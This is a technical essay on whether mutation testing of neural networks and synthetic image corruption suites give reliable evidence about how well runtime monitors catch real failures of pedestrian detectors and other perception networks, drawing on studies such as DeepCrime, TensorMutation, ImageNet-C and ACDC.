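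The size of a mutation can be measured by its effect, so that a mutation is small if the mutant and the original give different answers on only a few images. Coupling is then easy to satisfy but not very informative. A mutant with a large effect fails on many images, so almost any test set will expose it, including one designed for mutants with small effects. Most failures that remain at release are rare, and a result about large effects does little to predict them.

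The theory of masking applies only partly to networks. A network is a chain of layers, so an engineer can usually separate a change in an early layer from a change in a late one, as the theory requires. But a network that decides whether there is a person at a given spot has only two possible answers, and with *n* = 2 the formula gives a 50% chance of masking. A trained network also maps many slightly different activations to the same answer, so its later layers may mask an early error more often than a random function would.

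A second change that masks an early error on some images hardly matters for testing. If ten images each expose the error, and the second change masks it on each image independently with probability one half, the chance that the error escapes all ten is 1 in 1,024. With thousands of test images, coupling between simple and combined changes could well hold for networks. Coupling between network mutants and real faults is a separate question, and researchers have measured it directly.

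Masking doesn't matter for a monitor, because if the second change cancels the first, the detector still finds the pedestrian and there is no failure to catch. The theory explains why errors tend to reach the output, but not whether they show signs that a monitor could detect.

Programmers usually improve conventional software by editing the existing code, so the next version closely resembles the current one. Machine-learning developers more often replace the whole model. If a supplier replaces the network in a car, mutants of the old network are variants of a model the car no longer uses. Panichella and Liem compare replacing a model to having independent teams write the program again from scratch, and suggest that tests that ignore the internals may then be more sensible.

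### Monitors compared with tests

A test consists of an input and its right answer. The car needs a monitor because it can't run a test on inputs that nobody chose and that have no right answers to check against.

This difference undermines the analogy because a test gives the same result whatever caused the failure. If a test photograph shows a man in a wheelchair labelled "person", a detector that draws no box around him fails, whether an engineer deleted a layer or the training data contained too few wheelchair users. But the output of a monitor that reads confidence scores depends heavily on the cause. An altered network may give the man a score just below the reporting threshold, while the original network gives him a score near zero, as it would for an empty road.

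The software evidence on coupling comes from tests that include the correct answers. A supplier would need a new hypothesis that monitors which catch the failures of simple mutants also catch a large share of the failures of unaltered networks. This may be true of some monitors, but DeMillo and colleagues did not claim it, and the studies of ordinary software did not test it.

One reply is that software also has detectors that work without the correct output, such as the internal checks that stop many programs when their data look malformed. These checks closely resemble monitors. The Closure compiler, one of the programs in the study by Gay and Salahirad, has elaborate checks of this kind. Many mutants triggered them, and the tests then failed for different reasons than they had for the real bug. Fewer than 1% of the mutants in Closure were strongly coupled to a real fault, compared with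 9.9% overall, and only 6 of its 22 real faults had a strongly coupled mutant. This suggests that the checks caught mutants more readily than real bugs. The evidence comes from a single program in a study with another purpose, but if monitors behave like these checks, their detection rates will be higher on mutants than on real failures.

Another reply is that some monitors come close to having the right answer. A second detector, trained on images that do include wheelchair users and run beside the first, will often detect the man the first missed. The alarm then depends very little on why the first detector failed, so the analogy with a test is much stronger here than for a monitor that uses only the network's own confidence.

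However, mutation can make this kind of monitor look better than it is. An engineer who mutates the first detector does not change the second, so the two disagree on nearly every failure that the mutation causes. If both detectors learned from the same images, or from collections with the same gaps, both may miss the man in the wheelchair. They then agree that the road is empty, and the monitor raises no alarm. The supplier could measure a detection rate close to 100% on mutants and have no protection against a failure that the two networks share.

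### From coupling to a detection rate

Even if a monitor worked just like a test, coupling wouldn't imply that a monitor that detects 97% of mutants also detects 97% of failures on the road. In the usual formal version, which Gopinath and colleagues quote and criticise, tests that detect *all* simple faults will detect a high percentage of complex ones. A monitor that catches 97% of the simple failures doesn't meet that condition. In their own version, which drops the condition, a test that exposes a fault alone will very probably still expose it in combination with others. But this applies only to combinations that include the original fault, so it gives no detection rate for failures that contain no simple fault.

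Suppose, purely for illustration, that 73% of natural failures were coupled to mutants, a figure borrowed from Just and colleagues, and that the monitor caught 97% of those. Its overall coverage would be 71% if it caught none of the other 27%, which includes the man in the wheelchair, and 98% if it caught all of them. Testing on mutants cannot show where in this range the true figure lies. The calculation also favours the supplier, because Just and colleagues counted a fault as coupled if its test killed a single extra mutant, which falls far short of guaranteeing equal detection rates.

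The supplier's best evidence is the result for Space, where the average test suite detected 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults, a closer match than the theory required. But those are averages over 5,000 suites, and a buyer has only one monitor. Individual suites detected from 53% to 97% of the real faults, compared with 65% to 82% of the mutants. Some of the wider spread comes from having only 38 real faults. Just and colleagues also report that other researchers who repeated the work on Space with a different mutation tool found only a weak correlation between mutation score and real fault detection.

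The match also depends on which mutants researchers keep. Andrews and colleagues suggest that researchers who want a harder set could discard the mutants that many tests kill. Suppose a suite kills 75 of 100 mutants, and a researcher discards 40 easy ones that it killed. The score falls from 75% to 58% (35 of 60), although the tests and the real bugs haven't changed. A supplier makes the same kind of choice when deciding whether to remove mutants that seem too obvious, and that choice can change the monitor's detection rate by a similar amount. Andrews and colleagues knew that their choice of mutants gave about the right rate for Space only because they had 38 real faults to compare it with.

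## Mutated networks compared with real faults

Andrews and colleagues could check their mutants against real faults because the program Space came with 38 known faults. For a neural network, the same check requires a training program with a known mistake, a corrected version, and test inputs with the right answers. Researchers can then mutate the corrected version and see whether the mutants fail on the same inputs as the faulty version. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) applies this check to 86 real faults, using one tool that mutates a network before training and another that mutates it afterwards.

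### Mutating before and after training

To mutate a network before training, an engineer makes one change to the training program or its data, trains a new network and runs it on the test inputs. DeepCrime, the tool that Ahmed and colleagues used for this, has 24 mutation operators, which its developers derived from real mistakes found through forum posts, code repositories and interviews. Some operators change the data, for example by mislabeling or deleting some of the training examples. Others change the program, for example by lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, or by replacing the loss function, which measures the error that training reduces.

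Most of these operators have a setting, such as the percentage of examples to delete. DeepCrime searches for settings at which the tests can expose the mutant, but not trivially. For percentages it uses binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step.

To mutate a network after training, an engineer edits it directly. DeepMutation++ (unrelated to the Java tool DeepMutation) has eight operators for networks whose signals run only from input to output. They can add random noise to the weights or shuffle them. They can also set a neuron's output to zero, flip the output's sign, or swap the neuron with another, and they can remove, add or duplicate a layer. By default, the tool discards any mutant whose accuracy falls below 90% of the original's, so the remaining mutants are fairly mild.

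Deleting pedestrian labels and retraining the detector repeats a mistake that a labelling team could make, and the network learns from the damaged data as it would have in real development. Blocking a neuron only changes the finished network and doesn't reproduce a mistake that developers make.

However, retraining is slow. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites an experiment on LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, in which mutation analysis took more than 123 hours with DeepCrime and less than 49 minutes with DeepMutation++. That is a ratio of more than 150, but it comes from a single network, and a pedestrian detector takes far longer to train. Running many mutants is also slow. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski, Dapaah and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment with nearly 5,000 mutants of three networks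 that took about three weeks on a powerful server, because each mutant had to process 10,000 test inputs. A monitor's supplier may also have no access to the car maker's training data, in which case it can mutate only the finished network.

### Killing as a probability

A test of ordinary software usually gives the same result each time, so it either kills a mutant or doesn't. But training a network involves chance, such as in the starting weights and the order of the examples, so two networks trained by the same unaltered program give different outputs for some inputs. If one mutant fails to detect a pedestrian that one original network detected, the mutation may not be the cause.

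Researchers deal with this by training each version several times. Under DeepCrime's default rule, which Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, also applied, a test set kills a mutant if accuracy drops by an amount that is statistically significant and not negligible in size. That gives one verdict for the whole test set. To find out which inputs expose a mutant, Ahmed and colleagues calculated a killing probability for each input. They trained *n* original networks and *n* altered ones, paired them off, and counted the pairs in which the original is right and the altered network is wrong:

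$$KP_X(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} KI_{x_i}(t), \qquad KI_{x_i}(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } o_i(t) = y \text{ and } x_i(t) \neq y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *t* is the input, *y* is its right answer, o_i is the *i*-th original network, and x_i is the *i*-th altered network, either a mutant or a network with the real fault. With five trainings, if all five originals are right on an input and four of the five mutants are wrong, the input's killing probability is 0.8.

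By this definition, an input that the original network already gets wrong has a killing probability of zero. The man in the wheelchair is such a case if the corrected detector misses him every time it is trained. The miss is a natural failure, but it can't count for or against any mutant. The comparison with real faults therefore covers only failures that a fault causes on inputs the network would otherwise get right.

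### Coupling strength and overlap

Ahmed and colleagues used the killing probabilities to calculate two measures for each pair of a mutant *M* and a real fault *F*. Coupling strength (CS) is the share of the mutant's killing probability that the fault matches:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\sum_t \min\big(KP_M(t),\, KP_F(t)\big)}{\sum_t KP_M(t)}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how far the two profiles overlap, and it falls when either of them contains something that the other lacks:

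$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_t \min\big(KP_M(t),\, KP_F(t)\big)}{\sum_t \max\big(KP_M(t),\, KP_F(t)\big)}$$

An invented example with four test inputs shows how the two measures differ:

| Input | Mutant | Real fault | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

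CS is 1.4 / 2.0, or 0.70, and IoU is 1.4 / 2.8, or 0.50. The third input lowers only IoU because it usually exposes the real fault but never the mutant, and CS excludes failures that the mutant does not reproduce.

### Results for 86 real faults

The faults came from four public collections. CleanML supplied 19 faults in training data, such as missing values, wrong labels and duplicates. The other 67 were mistakes in training programs, with 25 from DeepFD, 18 from DeepLocalize and 24 from defect4ML. Many involved the wrong activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output), poorly chosen training settings or the wrong loss function. All the programs performed classification rather than object detection.

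Ahmed and colleagues trained every version five times. DeepCrime produced a median of 153 mutants per fault. They ran DeepMutation++ first with its default settings and then with settings that altered progressively more of the weights or neurons, from 1% to 100%. For each fault, they took the median score of each group of mutants.

DeepCrime had the highest median CS for 56 of the 86 faults (65%) and the highest median IoU for 64 (74%). Ahmed and colleagues awarded ties to DeepCrime, which inflates these counts. This includes any exact ties among the seven faults that scored close to zero on both measures, often because nearly every network got every test input right. The statistical tests compared the medians directly, so the tie rule doesn't affect them. DeepCrime scored significantly higher than both versions of DeepMutation++ on both measures, with medium to large effects.

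DeepCrime mutants matched real faults better than DeepMutation++ mutants did, but the match was only partial. For most DeepCrime operators, the median CS was about 0.5 to 0.6 and the median IoU was only about 0.15 to 0.25. The best DeepMutation++ operators, which change weights or neurons, reached a CS of up to about 0.50 and an IoU below 0.20. Those that add, remove or duplicate layers did worst. A typical DeepCrime mutant therefore fails mostly on inputs that also expose the real fault, but the two failure profiles overlap little overall.

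Even the CS figures may partly reflect chance in training. The operator that removes the validation set was among the three best, with a CS of about 0.60. A validation set is used to check progress during training, and the network doesn't normally learn from it. Using matched random seeds in the TensorMutation study, Ahmed and colleagues found that removing this set left the trained weights unchanged in 13 of the 17 networks where the operator applied. An operator that usually has no effect can hardly imitate a real fault. Its high score more likely arises because some inputs lie so close to the boundary between two answers that almost any retraining can flip them, and the real fault flips many of them too. This is an inference, because the two studies used partly different networks. A simple control would be to retrain the corrected program with a new random seed and score the result as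 if it were a mutant.

Mutants resembled data faults less than program faults. On CleanML, DeepCrime still led for most faults, but both tools scored lower than on the other collections. IoU stayed below 0.4 throughout, whereas a few mutants of the other programs matched the real fault almost perfectly. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that existing operators can't fully express how real data goes wrong. This is a serious weakness for monitors of perception networks, where a gap in the training images or a labelling mistake, such as skipping pedestrians behind parked cars, may well be the main cause of a dangerous miss.

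### How much of a real fault a mutant reproduces

CS divides the overlap by the mutant's total. A coverage figure depends more on the reverse share, which divides the same overlap by the real fault's total and so gives the part of the fault that the mutant reproduces. Ahmed and colleagues don't report it, but for a single pair it follows from the two measures that they do report. Let *A* be the mutant's total killing probability, *B* the fault's total, and *I* the sum of the smaller values. On every input, the smaller and larger values add up to the mutant's value plus the fault's, so the larger values sum to A + B − I. Then

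$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{A + B - I}{I} = \frac{1}{\mathrm{CS}} + \frac{B}{I} - 1$$

and the reverse share, *R*, is

$$R = \frac{I}{B} = \frac{1}{\dfrac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} + 1 - \dfrac{1}{\mathrm{CS}}}$$

In the example with four inputs, the formula gives 1 / (2 + 1 − 1.43), or 0.64, which matches 1.4 / 2.2 from the table. For a pair with a CS of 0.55 and an IoU of 0.20, both within the typical range for DeepCrime, it gives about 0.24. A mutant with these scores would fail to reproduce about three quarters of the real fault's killing probability.

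Putting published medians into this formula isn't strictly valid, because the median CS and the median IoU may belong to different mutants and different faults, and the formula isn't linear. A proper estimate would first calculate *R* for each pair and then take the median.

The TensorMutation study offers firmer evidence. It compares the total killing probability of mutants with that of real faults, and a mutant can't reproduce more of a fault than its own total. On ten networks whose real faults caused at least 50 failures, the median ratio of mutant total to fault total was 0.237 for DeepCrime. The median reverse share on those networks therefore can't exceed 0.237, however closely the mutants' failures match the fault's.

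In one extreme case in the study, the IoU for DeepCrime was 0.008, the highest value that the difference in totals allowed. Such a mutant fails only where the real fault fails, so its CS is a perfect 1, but it reproduces less than 1% of the fault's failures.

When the reverse share is low, the supplier learns little about how many of the real fault's failures the monitor catches. Suppose that, for the pair with *R* at 0.24, the monitor catches 97% of the failures that the mutant reproduces. It could then catch anywhere from 23% to 99% of the real fault's failures, depending on how many it catches of those the mutant leaves out. The 97% would also rest partly on irrelevant cases, because with a CS of 0.55 almost half of the mutant's killing probability has no counterpart in the fault.

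The median fault had 153 DeepCrime mutants, and each fails on somewhat different inputs, so a supplier who uses hundreds of them may reproduce far more of a fault than any one mutant does. Some individual mutants are also very close to the real fault. In *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, many operators produced a few mutants with an IoU above 0.6. But a detection rate averages over all the mutants, and a supplier can't pick out the realistic ones without the real fault to compare them with. The same difficulty arose with Java mutants, most of which behaved unlike the real bug even when an exact match existed.

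The low overlap may also reflect the choice of real faults. DeepCrime avoids trivial mutants, but nobody adjusted the severity of the real faults. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that developers notice and report the faults with the most visible effects. In one of the collected cases, a programmer asked for help with a network that recognised handwritten digits correctly only 10% of the time. Nobody would release a network that inaccurate in a car, so the faults that remain after release are probably milder. Mild mutants could therefore resemble those faults better than they resemble the collected ones. These studies cannot settle this, because they contain no faults from released safety-critical systems.

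### How real the real faults are

The comparison also assumes that the collected faults are genuine. For *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Gunel Jahangirova and four colleagues traced faults back to the forum posts and code changes from which they came. They examined 490 faults in five collections and found 305 of them suitable for study. A fault counted as realistic if it met four conditions:

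- The faulty program matches the one in the original report.
- The fix matches the reported fix.
- The training data matches the data in the report.
- The data is realistic.

Only 47 of the 305 faults, or 15.4%, met all four.

Some of the departures are large. In one forum post, a programmer was predicting the toxicity of chemicals and asked why the network never gave a negative number. The people who built the collection didn't have the programmer's data file, so they split the post's list of expected values into eight columns and trained the network on that. None of the original inputs remained. In another case, they added new activation functions and a different batch size (the number of examples per training step) to a fix that had originally corrected one line.

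Jahangirova and her colleagues then tried to reproduce the faults by running each faulty and corrected program 20 times. A fault that lowered performance counted as reproduced only if the worst run of the corrected program was at least as good as the best run of the faulty one. They reproduced 49 of the 90 faults they attempted, or 54%. For 43 of the 90, they had waived the two conditions on data, because these faults concern mismatched array sizes and do not depend on the data's content. Such faults typically stop the program from running, so a monitor would never encounter them. A collection devoted to them also supplied 142 of the 305 faults in the realism check, so neither the 54% nor the percentage from that check describes only faults that lead to wrong outputs.

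Three of the five collections supplied 67 of Ahmed and colleagues' 86 faults. Ahmed and colleagues required each program to run and to come with test data, but they did not apply the four realism conditions, so some of their "real" faults may be partly the work of the people who built the collections. One fault has a test set of 200 inputs, only two of them distinct. Every mutation tool in the TensorMutation study scored zero on this fault.

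The 86 faults are also not fully independent. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* notes that 34 of the 52 faults in DeepFD come from the same sources as faults in DeepLocalize, although the two teams reproduced them separately. The statistical tests treat each fault as a separate observation, so they probably overstate the certainty of the result. DeepCrime's lead is large enough that it may well remain under a stricter count of independent faults.

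Kim and colleagues checked the 58 faults in DeepFD against their sources, tried to reproduce them and kept only nine. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* gives two of those nine as examples of unrealistic cases, even though the two studies have the same five authors. One is the digit classifier with the extra changes to its fix. The other uses training data in which every example is all ones or all zeros. Kim and colleagues checked whether each fault matched its source, and this one did because the programmer had posted the artificial data too.

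Seven of the nine faults combine at least two kinds of mistake, and one combines five. DeepCrime makes one change at a time, which may partly explain why its mutants tend to be milder than the real faults. An engineer could apply several operators in turn, but would have to guess which mistakes occur together.

Kim and colleagues searched for other ways to repair each faulty program and found an average of 28 alternatives per real fault that performed at least as well as the known fix. These alternatives often differed from the known fix in several settings. Killing probabilities are calculated by comparing a faulty network with one particular corrected network. A different but equally good correction would get different inputs right, which would change the CS and IoU of every mutant. Panichella and Liem object that nobody can identify the correct network, and in practice this means that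 a mutant's measured realism depends partly on which repair the researchers choose.

### Selecting and learning better mutants

Few mutants are realistic, so one way to improve a set is to drop the operators and settings that rarely produce good ones. Ahmed, Makedonski, Dapaah and colleagues scored mutants on realism, measured by IoU, and on resistance, which is high when few inputs kill a mutant and those inputs kill few other mutants. The two qualities were largely independent. In two of the three collections they used for selection, about a quarter of the mutants scored high on both, about a quarter scored low on both, and the rest scored high on only one.

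A supplier might remove easy mutants to make a test of the monitor more demanding. The remaining mutants will be harder to kill, but there is no reason to expect them to be more like real faults. Mutants are killed by tests that have the right answers, so one that is hard to kill may be easy or difficult for a monitor to detect.

Ahmed, Makedonski, Dapaah and colleagues kept only groups of settings in which at least a quarter of the mutants scored above the median on both qualities. They chose the groups using three collections and tested them on the fourth, defect4ML. The number of mutants fell by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194, while the share that scored high on both qualities rose from 22.1% to 26.6%. Median realism hardly changed, so the method more than halves the work of mutation but leaves the typical mutant about as unrealistic as before.

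TensorMutation is a tool that tries to produce mutants like DeepCrime's without the retraining that DeepCrime requires. Its developers trained original networks and their DeepCrime mutants in matched pairs, so that each weight in the original corresponds to the same weight in the mutant. They collected 25,252 such pairs from 71 small networks, then trained another network to predict how a given mutation changes the weights. To make a new mutant, TensorMutation adds the predicted changes to the weights of a trained network.

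The study tested the tool on 12 networks with real faults. It included a control that changed the weights by the same amount as TensorMutation but in random directions:

| Source of mutants | Median IoU with the real fault |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

Only the difference between TensorMutation and DeepMutation++ was statistically significant. With 12 networks, the study could easily have missed a real advantage over DeepCrime or the random control, so the order of the first three is uncertain.

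The random control's changes don't correspond to any mistake a developer could make, yet they scored close to DeepCrime's median. DeepCrime scored higher than the control on seven of the ten networks where the two differed, so its realistic operators probably contribute something. But much of the overlap between a mutant and a real fault seems to come from disturbing the network by a suitable amount, since some inputs fail under almost any disturbance. A supplier who reports that a set of mutants overlaps with real faults should therefore compare that overlap with the overlap produced by random changes of the same size.

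TensorMutation has so far worked only on multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next. Its developers haven't tested it on the convolutional or transformer networks that process camera images.

### Test inputs and monitor alarms

All of these studies score test inputs with known right answers, and none of the scores involves a monitor's alarms. CS and IoU record only whether an answer is wrong, so even a mutant with an IoU of 1 can differ from the real fault in its confidence, its internal activations and the wrong answers it gives.

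For a monitor that reads activations, the result on mutants can also depend heavily on how the engineer runs the test. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when an image's activations are far from those stored for the training images. If an engineer blocks several neurons in the trained detector without updating the stored activations, every image produces unusual activations, whether or not the detector finds the pedestrian. The monitor may then flag nearly all the failures and nearly all the correct outputs, because it is detecting the engineer's edit. Retraining causes a similar problem, since a neuron in the new network may respond to something quite different from the neuron in the same position in the old one.

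A real training fault would already be in the network when the developer set up the monitor, so the stored activations would come from the faulty network. To imitate this, the developer has to set up the monitor again for each mutant and adjust its threshold to the same false alarm rate. This would give a detection rate for the mutants, and the same procedure on the network with the real fault would give a second rate. Comparing the two would test directly whether mutants predict how well the monitor detects real faults, and neither CS nor IoU can replace that comparison.

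## Image corruption suites compared with natural shifts

A corruption suite lets a developer test the monitor beside the exact network that the car will use, without retraining anything. An engineer can produce thousands of failures in an afternoon by corrupting already labelled photographs. This helps a car maker only if results on corrupted images carry over to natural distribution shifts, which are differences between the training data and the unmodified images that a network receives in use.

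Corrupted copies also have the same gaps as the source photographs. If those photographs include no wheelchair users, a suite that corrupts each one in 75 ways still won't test the detector on wheelchair users.

### The standard suite

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard suite, ImageNet-C. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by the object they show, and applied 15 corruptions in four groups:

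- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph. The programs add some variation, so each photograph gets its own pattern of fog, for example. But this fog doesn't thicken with distance, unlike fog computed from scene depth.

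To score a network *f* on a corruption *c*, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its error rates *E* over the five severities *s* and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error rates adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others. The overall score is the mean of the 15 values. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, scored 76.7%, so its error rates on corrupted images averaged about three quarters of AlexNet's.

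Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set of corruptions, weighted by approximately how often each occurs in the real world. A coverage figure needs the same kind of weights. The published score, however, weights all corruptions equally, so zoom blur, which appears when a camera moves rapidly towards an object, counts as much as fog regardless of city or season. The 15 corruptions don't include rain, and the closest to night is a change in brightness.

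### Severity and the detection rate

According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, the corruptions range from "negligible to pulverizing". Somebody has to choose how much of each severity to include, and that choice can decide a monitor's detection rate. In this invented example, a supplier runs a pedestrian detector and its monitor on 1,000 artificially foggy images at each severity:

| Severity | Detector failures | Monitor's detection rate | Failures caught |
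|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| 2 | 40 | 45% | 18 |
| 3 | 100 | 70% | 70 |
| 4 | 300 | 90% | 270 |
| 5 | 500 | 98% | 490 |

The average of the five rates is 65%. If the supplier pools all 960 failures, the monitor catches 852 of them, or 89%. The pooled rate is higher because the detector fails most often at the severities where the monitor does best. At the top severity alone, the monitor catches 98%. All three calculations use the same monitor, detector and fog program.

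Real fog failures may be mostly mild. Suppose that 40% are like severity 1, 40% like severity 2 and 20% like severity 3. Even if the monitor catches natural failures at exactly the rates in the table, it catches only 40% of fog failures overall. The gap is an error of mix if each severity is treated as a separate kind of failure. To correct it, an analyst would need to know which severity a real foggy morning corresponds to, but the levels are defined by program settings rather than metres of visibility.

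Researchers often set severity levels by how well people or networks perform. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tuned a newer suite so that either human observers or a standard vision network did no better than chance at the highest level. This is a sensible way to build a difficult test, but it doesn't show how often such severe degradation occurs.

### Effective robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that newer networks did better on corrupted images mostly because they were more accurate in general. The error rate on clean images fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, but corruption added about as many errors to ResNet-50 as to AlexNet.

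Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore separated robustness from accuracy. They plotted the accuracy of standard networks on clean images against their accuracy on shifted images and fitted a curve, β, which predicts one from the other. The effective robustness of a network *f* is its accuracy on shifted images beyond that prediction:

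$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on clean images and acc₂ is accuracy on shifted ones. In an example from Taori and colleagues, network A falls from 80% to 75% and network B falls from 90% to 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images. But if standard networks with the same clean accuracies typically reach 70% and 80% on the shifted images, A has an effective robustness of 5 points and B has −4.

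Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions, including synthetic corruptions and seven natural shifts. One of the natural shifts consists of images selected because a network fails on them. For their main comparison, they used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating the procedure used to build ImageNet's test set. Networks do worse on these photographs than on the original test set, even though the photographs have no added fog or noise.

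Among networks with non-standard training or design, effective robustness on image corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Several networks that were much more robust to corruption gained little or nothing on ImageNetV2. Robustness to some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts of this kind better than robustness to others. But networks trained on those two corruptions still had little effective robustness on natural images, so the link doesn't seem to be causal.

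The correlation is low partly because effective robustness varied so little, and a quantity that barely varies rarely correlates strongly with anything. Even the best of the highly accurate networks gained only about two points of effective robustness on shifts like ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-R, however, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, combining two training methods that alter images artificially produced 11.2 points. Training on synthetic changes can therefore help with some natural shifts.

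Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, though unevenly. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

### Corruptions that resemble the training data

A network can also do well on a suite because its training images resembled the test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage researchers from training on the suite's corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found that leaving out the exact corruptions may not be enough. They trained networks with augmentations, random changes to training images meant to make a network more robust. None of the augmentations was motion blur, but some overlaid shifted copies of an image on each other, which looks much like a blur. Networks trained on those images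 did significantly better on motion blur, while training with colour changes brought no gain.

Mintun and colleagues then used a network's internal features to measure how similar 512 combinations of augmentations were to each of the 15 corruptions. For 12 of the 15, networks trained on augmentations more similar to a corruption tended to make fewer errors on it, with rank correlations above 0.6.

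They also built a new suite from ten corruptions that were as unlike those in ImageNet-C as possible. They chose the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had about the same error rate on both suites, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new one. All seven augmentation methods they tested did worse on the new suite than on ImageNet-C, by 0.7 to 7.3 percentage points.

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, had nearly equal error rates on ImageNet-C, at 49.2% and 49.3%. On the new suite, AugMix had a clearly lower error rate, 52.4% compared with 56.6%. Patch Gaussian's advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points on ImageNet-C to 1.1 on the new suite.

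A monitor could also benefit if the images used to tune it resemble the test corruptions. If the supplier tuned it on images with added noise, a high detection rate on the suite's three kinds of noise is weak evidence of how well it will work with glare or a dirty lens. The car maker should ask which image changes the supplier used to train the detector and tune the monitor, including any that are similar but not identical to the test corruptions.

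The problem is larger for networks trained on photographs from the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of web images, and easily found pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and compression much like those in ImageNet-C. They designed LAION-C around six artificial distortions that should be rare online, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. Modern networks' scores level off on ImageNet-C but differ widely on LAION-C.

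Some of that difference arises because Li and colleagues tuned LAION-C to be hard. More direct evidence comes from a network trained on two billion web images, which they trained further on pictures with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, but fell from 99.8% to 99.2% on clean images. Training on a distortion can therefore greatly raise the score on that distortion without making the network better at ordinary pictures.

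A detector that has learned from many real foggy pictures may well cope better with real fog, so exposure isn't necessarily bad for the car maker. But a suite of familiar corruptions no longer tests how the detector and its monitor handle something new. If the training data contained many blurred images, a monitor that measures distance from that data may also classify blurred images as ordinary and so miss failures on them.

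Web-scale training seems to help networks handle more than the kinds of distortion they saw in training. On LAION-C, the best networks matched or beat the best of 19 human observers, although the distortions were probably new to the networks. Li and colleagues see this as substantial progress in handling unexpected input. LAION-C is a better test of how networks handle novel input than ImageNet-C, but it is no closer to the mix of failures that occurs on a road, where cameras don't turn pedestrians into mosaics.

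### Corrupted street scenes and real bad weather

ACDC, a public dataset of street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, allows a comparison more relevant to driving than ImageNetV2 does. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) used it to test semantic segmentation networks, which assign every pixel of an image to a class such as road or person.

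All the networks had learned from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes from 50 cities in typical weather. Agnihotri and colleagues ran each network on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with the 15 standard corruptions. They scored the results by how well the predicted regions overlapped the true ones, and then checked whether the networks that did well on the synthetic images also did well on the real ones:

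| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Networks that handled the corruptions well on average also tended to handle real-world bad weather well. Synthetic snow was the best predictor, although it looks different from real snow. Results on synthetic frost, which is a partly transparent picture of frost laid over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than results on synthetic fog did.

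The Cityscapes comparison covers 26 combinations of network design and feature extractor. If these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from −0.04 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. Many of them are closely related, so the real uncertainty is greater. Synthetic snow is probably a better predictor than synthetic fog. These results may not hold for very different networks.

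Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to photograph natural shifts, because synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy. Their results don't support so strong a conclusion. They tested only severity 3, because they considered severity 1 too weak and severity 5 too strong, and the correlations were weakest for fog and night, two conditions that matter a great deal to car makers.

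### Why the correlations differ

Taori and colleagues removed the effect of clean accuracy before calculating their 0.24, but Agnihotri and colleagues did not, which could explain much of the difference. A network that is good at labelling street scenes in clear weather is usually fairly good in both real and artificial fog, so the two scores can rise together even if the artificial fog is a poor imitation.

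In segmentation and object detection, models that perform better on clean images also tend to perform better on corrupted ones. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a benchmark study of 76 segmentation networks and 61 object detectors, found a positive correlation between clean and corrupted performance for segmentation and a strong positive correlation for detection.

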